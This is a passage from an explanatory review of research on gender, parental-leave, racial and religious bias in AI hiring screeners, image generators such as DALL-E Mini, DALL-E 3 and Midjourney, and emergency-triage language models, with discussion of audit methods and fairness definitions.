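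*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, reports an experiment with six models, 98 occupations and 35,280 computer-written CVs. The average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in occupations where fewer than one worker in ten is a woman. The Melbourne test covered only six occupations, which may be too few to reveal a pattern like this.

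*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as those without one, and all ten leaned towards yes. These answers are encouraging, but they don't establish whether current models still mark parents down, since the recruiters in the UniBank study also gave sensible criteria and then ranked men higher. Testing this would require giving the models the CVs.

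### Applications to real employers

A correspondence study sends matched fictitious applications to real employers and compares the replies. It avoids the main weakness of a panel or a chatbot test, because the employers believe they are hiring. Njoto, Cheong and colleagues used this method with 211 job advertisements in the United States for *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems* (2025). As in 2020, they chose one male-dominated, one female-dominated and one gender-balanced occupation. They varied the applicant's gender and whether the applicant had taken a long leave to care for children.

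Fathers who had taken long leave to stay at home with a child were penalised most, followed by mothers who had done the same. Women without leave fared better, and men without leave did best. ChatGPT had shown no such difference between mothers and fathers.

The authors conclude that there is bias in both "algorithmic and human hiring decisions", but response rates alone cannot distinguish the two. If a father hears nothing, software may have rejected his CV before anyone read it, or a recruiter may have read it and chosen someone else. To tell which happened, researchers would need an employer's records of who was rejected at each stage, or a comparison of similar employers with and without screening software. The ChatGPT result makes an automated penalty plausible, but it came from a different system and was not specific to fathers.

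The sample is also small for such a detailed ranking. Four kinds of applicant in three occupations make twelve combinations, so if each employer received one application, there would be fewer than 18 advertisements per combination.

Schmieder, Weichselbaumer and colleagues (2024), in *Parental Leave and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, ran a much larger correspondence study in Germany. Between September 2019 and July 2021 they sent 8,244 applications, one to each employer, for jobs as office clerks, industrial clerks and automotive technicians. All the applicants had one child. Fathers had taken no parental leave, two months or twelve months, and mothers had taken two or twelve months.

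Twelve months of leave hurt only fathers who applied to be automotive technicians, a job in which 5 per cent of employees are women. Their chance of an interview was about five percentage points lower than that of fathers without leave, but this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. Leave made no significant difference to fathers in the other two occupations, and the length of leave made no significant difference to mothers in any of the three.

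Gender mattered more. Mothers were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely than fathers who had taken no leave to get an interview for office clerk jobs, and less likely by about the same margin for automotive technician jobs. The language models in *Automating inequality?* showed a similar but much weaker pattern.

The German study therefore only partly supports the American one, though the two may be compatible. The German applicants' children were between three and five, so the leave was some years in the past, and applicants who had taken a year off were a year older so that everyone had the same work experience. More than 90 per cent of German mothers take over ten months of leave, so an employer learns little from seeing it on a mother's CV. Schmieder and colleagues also describe a 2018 American experiment by Weisshaar, in which parents who had left work to care for their family did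 worse than applicants who had lost their jobs. That suggests American employers object to the reason for the gap as well as its length. But Weisshaar found no difference between mothers and fathers, so the evidence for a particular penalty for fathers still comes mainly from the 211 advertisements.

### Blind screening and regulation

Cheong's studies agree most on time out of work. He and Ruppanner predicted in 2020 that it would count against applicants, and it did with both ChatGPT and American employers. The results on gender differ. The student panel preferred men, ChatGPT favoured neither gender, and the American employers treated men best or worst depending on leave.

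This matters for blind screening, the removal of names and other signs of identity from a CV before anyone assesses it. Frermann and colleagues wrote that it may work for human recruiters but does not work for AI. The UniBank study supports the claim about human recruiters, since the panel apparently reacted to gender and little else. But in the same article they call it nearly impossible to hide gender from "AI and humans", which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

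*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese CVs and found that all of them favoured women. Telling the models to be neutral made no meaningful difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect. Models can often work out gender from the rest of a CV, as the 2022 study found, but they don't necessarily use it. In *Automating inequality?*, a program still identified gender with 81 per cent accuracy after the researchers had removed direct references.

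In 2022, Yang and colleagues wrote more cautiously that removing names should not be the "be-all-and-end-all" of fair hiring, which fits the evidence better. Blind screening is an inexpensive protection against name-based bias, and employers have reason to keep it, but it cannot protect a parent whose CV shows a year at home. Hiding the dates would help a little, but the parent would still have less experience to list.

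Frermann and colleagues want regulation, careful audits and more work on proxies. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act also classifies recruitment systems as high-risk.

Audits can miss bias because of how they are carried out. A Stanford-led study of the hiring platform pymetrics found that earlier audits had missed racial disparities because they pooled the results (reported in General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*). About 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if they had passed at the same rate as the most successful racial group for each position. Audits can also find bias that isn't there. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forcing a model to choose between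 two CVs made one group appear to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of another, because the CVs' format and order influenced the model's choices.

Carrasco Farré recommends auditing one occupation at a time. Cheong's studies suggest that audits should also test parental leave separately, for both mothers and fathers. In 2023, ChatGPT would have passed an audit that compared only men with women.

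## Audits of image generators and health data

Cheong has worked on two audits of image generators and on bias in hospital data. Given a prompt of a word or two, such as "pilot", an image generator produces a picture of a person whose sex and skin colour the user never mentioned. Researchers can audit the generator by entering many such prompts and counting how often each sex and skin colour appears.

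### Occupations in DALL-E Mini

DALL-E Mini, a free, open-source imitation of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, went viral in 2022. Its developers trained it on about 15 million captioned images. They warned users in a note under the tool that it might "reinforce or exacerbate societal biases" because the training data came unfiltered from the internet (quoted in Futurism, *That AI Image Generator Is Spitting Out Some Awfully Racist Stuff*, 2022).

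In *Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images* (2024), Cheong, Abedin, Alfano, Ruppanner and six colleagues prompted DALL-E Mini with occupations, often in a single word. People then coded the results as male or female and as white or non-white. The program tended to show dozens of occupations as all male or all female. Pilots, builders and plumbers, for example, were men.

Most real pilots and plumbers are men too, so the team used American labour statistics as a benchmark. Suppose that about one pilot in ten is a woman. A generator that matched the workforce would draw about ten women in 100 pictures of pilots. If it drew only three, or none, it would be exaggerating the real imbalance.

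An all-male batch of pictures is weak evidence of exaggeration when the batch is small and the job really is male-dominated. If 90 per cent of pilots are men, a generator that copied the workforce perfectly would still produce ten male pilots in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). It would produce 100 in a row less than once in 30,000 attempts.

The results for judges and poets are more telling because they reverse the present gender balance rather than copying or exaggerating it. Marinus Ferreira, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney and one of Cheong's co-authors on the DALL-E Mini study, reports in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (2024) that the program drew mostly men for both occupations, although most Americans in them are women. One possible reason is that the internet has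 many portraits of poets from the past.

The program drew roughly equal numbers of white and non-white pastors and rappers, while the labour data show both groups as mostly white. That comparison is doubtful for rappers because the American statistics count them with other musicians and singers, so the program may have represented them more accurately than the labour data do.

### Religion as an unspoken default

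Counting stereotypes can miss what the French critic Roland Barthes called exnomination, in which a dominant group becomes the unspoken default and only other groups are marked as different. *Now you see me, now you don't* (Alfano, Abedin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two invented headlines about murders. Both are accurate, but only the second identifies the killer's group. When the killer is a white man, the headline is "Two slain in bar fight". When he is an immigrant, it is "Sudanese Muslim slays two citizens in bar fight".

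The team, which included Cheong, tested whether DALL-E Mini treats Christianity this way. They preregistered the prediction that prompts naming no religion would produce recognisable Christians more often than members of other faiths. They combined five adjectives with twelve nouns to make 60 prompts, such as "devout boy" and "religious people", and generated ten images for each on 25 August 2022.

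Three of the authors coded each batch independently, and Cheong was among the coders. They had no written rules for each religion, because the same clue can mean different things. A robe counted as Muslim dress in front of a mosque but not against a blank background. They went with the majority view and dropped an image if all three disagreed. The shares for each adjective were as follows:

| Adjective | Christian | Muslim | Hindu | Buddhist | No clear religion |
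|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Holy | 73% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Pious | 7% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 81% |
| Religious | 32% | 22% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| Spiritual | 7% | 0% | 9% | 41% | 44% |

Christians were the largest recognisable group for three adjectives and Buddhists for the other two. On average, Christians made up about half of the images with a recognisable religion, compared with 31 per cent of the world's population. Alfano and colleagues conclude that the results partly support their prediction. They also identify Muslims as the least recognisable group on average, although Hindus appeared slightly less often in the published totals.

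Images from the same prompt were often nearly alike, so the 600 images amount to something closer to 60 observations, and changing a few nouns in the prompts could change the totals. For example, all the classified images for "holy man" were Hindu and all those for "holy men" were Christian, while 90 per cent of those for "holy people" were Muslim. The prompts were also all in English, which the researchers expect to favour Christian imagery. The coders agreed least about "spiritual", which produced many neon figures in the lotus position that some coders called Hindu or Buddhist and others left unclassified.

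Most images for "devout" and "pious" showed no clear religion. Many looked like pop groups or anime characters, and "devout man" produced shirtless pictures like those on dating sites. Alfano and colleagues suggest the model may have learned from jokes and memes with muscular men, which they found when they searched a database of training images for "devout men". Or the words may be so rare in captions that the model treats them as "devoted" and draws devoted fans. The researchers present both explanations as guesses, since nobody can trace a picture back through a model with some 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

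They are less careful about gender. They report that "child" and "person" usually came out male while "children" and "people" usually came out female, and they suggest that the program had learned to associate men with independence and women with relationships. Their tables do not show this pattern for the plural words, which leaves little for the theory to explain. Of the ten prompts with "children" or "people", five leaned male, four leaned female and one was balanced.

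To explain how the images could affect viewers, the paper draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people judge what is appropriate partly by what they usually see. If generated pictures became common and mostly showed Christians, viewers might start to see other faiths as departures from the norm. That is plausible, but the study measured only the pictures. To test it, researchers would have to show different sets of images to different groups of people and compare their attitudes.

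### Longer prompts and newer generators

Ferreira's own study tested whether more detailed prompts would reveal finer biases. He took poets and judges from the DALL-E Mini results to study gender, and pastors and rappers to study race. He used ChatGPT-4o to write 20 short scenes for each occupation, without names or demographic details. Half were neutral in tone and half slightly negative. He then used ChatGPT-4o to turn each scene into a prompt for DALL-E 3, a much more capable generator than DALL-E Mini.

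Of the 80 images, 76 had a man as the main subject, and the four exceptions were poets. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men. Women appeared in the background of 60 images but were rarely the main subject. The only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival", apparently with a group from the Indian subcontinent. Ferreira takes this as a sign that the system shows non-white people mainly in settings that people already associate with them.

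Ferreira had expected more detailed prompts to produce more varied pictures, but they produced less varied ones. Alfano and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier made DALL-E's pictures more diverse by editing prompts behind the scenes, such as changing "doctor" to "Asian female doctor". Ferreira thinks long prompts may get around such measures. In a separate test, he asked ChatGPT-4o to write about pastors and give them a gender and ethnicity. Of 20 pastors, 15 were non-white and ten were women. The same product thus produced opposite results for the same job in text and in pictures.

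The cause of the bias is hard to isolate. It might have entered when ChatGPT wrote the scene, when it rewrote the scene as a prompt, or when DALL-E 3 drew the picture, and OpenAI's hidden adjustments also affect the result. Ferreira suspects that feedback from OpenAI's users, who are not typical of the population, also pushed the system towards uniform pictures, but he could not check this.

The sample of 80 images is small, Ferreira coded all of them himself, and he calls the study an exploratory pilot. The 20 white male judges are still hard to attribute to chance, given that most American judges are women. In a larger audit of the same generator, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had human reviewers classify 2,800 DALL-E 3 images of occupations, activities and good or bad personal traits. They also found that some prompts were disproportionately associated with particular races or genders.

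OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's image generator, so these results describe an older system. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, an audit from October 2026, covers Midjourney, another popular generator. It prompted Midjourney twice for each of 67 occupations, once naming the occupation and once describing the role, without specifying a gender. Of the 134 images, 73.9 per cent showed a man. The share was 82.1 per cent when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 per cent when it described the role. Midjourney's measured bias therefore depends on the wording of the prompt, and an audit that used only one wording would have missed this gap of 16 percentage points.

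When the prompt named the job, Midjourney drew women for 11 occupations. Official figures exist for eight of these, and seven of the eight employ more women than men. Midjourney seems to draw whichever gender is more common in an occupation, which would match the real majority but exaggerate it, for example from 60 to 100 per cent. But the audit used only one image per occupation for each wording, so it does not show whether Midjourney would draw a woman every time or only most of the time.

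Ferreira raises a deeper problem with benchmarks. A prompt for "a technology conference" has no correct answer, because a conference in Silicon Valley draws a different crowd from one in Nairobi. He is right about generic scenes, and the same is true of occupations, since a user in Nairobi who types "judge" has not asked for an American judge. Labour statistics can still show that a generator's images differ from one country's workforce, but they cannot establish what it should draw. A generator that matched the workforce exactly would also reproduce the results of past exclusion.

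### Hospital data

Cheong's 2022 research contract concerned triage notes from hospitals in Victoria, Australia. Emergency department nurses type these short notes when they sort new arrivals by urgency. According to its title, the project aimed to find and reduce biases in language-processing models based on the notes. Bias in medical software can affect how long someone waits for treatment. The University of Melbourne lists the project but gives no results.

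Triage notes are difficult to analyse because staff write them quickly, with many abbreviations and spelling mistakes. *Development of a Self-Harm Monitoring System for Victoria*, which describes a separate project, covers 497,480 visits to the Royal Melbourne Hospital between 2012 and 2017. The project needed its own dictionary to correct the notes. If nurses write less, or write differently, about some groups of patients, a program that uses the notes could serve those patients worse even if the notes never mention the group.

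Other researchers have tested for bias in triage by adapting the matched applications used in hiring research. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on real emergency records, then changed only the patient's sex in the notes. The models rated women as less severely ill than men with identical clinical details. This isolates the effect of sex on the ratings but does not establish the source of the bias, which could be the nurses' past decisions or the text used in the models' earlier training.

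A candidate's sex should not affect a rating for an office job, but the same abdominal pain can point to different illnesses in men and women. Some difference in patients' ratings may therefore be medically justified, and an auditor needs doctors or records of patients' outcomes to judge how much.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 proxies, each in a positive and a negative version, and found discriminatory behaviour that worked through them. Removing the patient's sex or race from the notes would not be enough to prevent bias, just as removing names from CVs is not, because other details can stand in for what was removed.

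In 2026 Cheong published *Auditing for equity*, an article on desirable features for audits of bias in data-driven health systems. Equity in health care usually means that people receive care according to their needs, which is harder to check than whether a program treats everyone alike. For example, American health systems used a program that picked patients for extra care using a score based on how much they were predicted to cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses.

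In 2019, researchers compared a program's scores for patients with how ill the patients were, and found that cost was acting as a faulty proxy for need. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers would have found nothing wrong if they had checked only whether patients with equal scores got equal treatment. They could identify both the cause and the harm because they knew what the program was predicting and had health data to compare it with.

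Even with good records, auditors have to choose a definition of fairness. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* lists several, including demographic parity, under which a program must select the same share of each group, and equalised odds, under which its error rates must be the same for each group. If 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women in a waiting room need urgent care, a program that selects exactly those patients satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. To select equal shares, it would have to pass over some men who need urgent care or select some women who don't.
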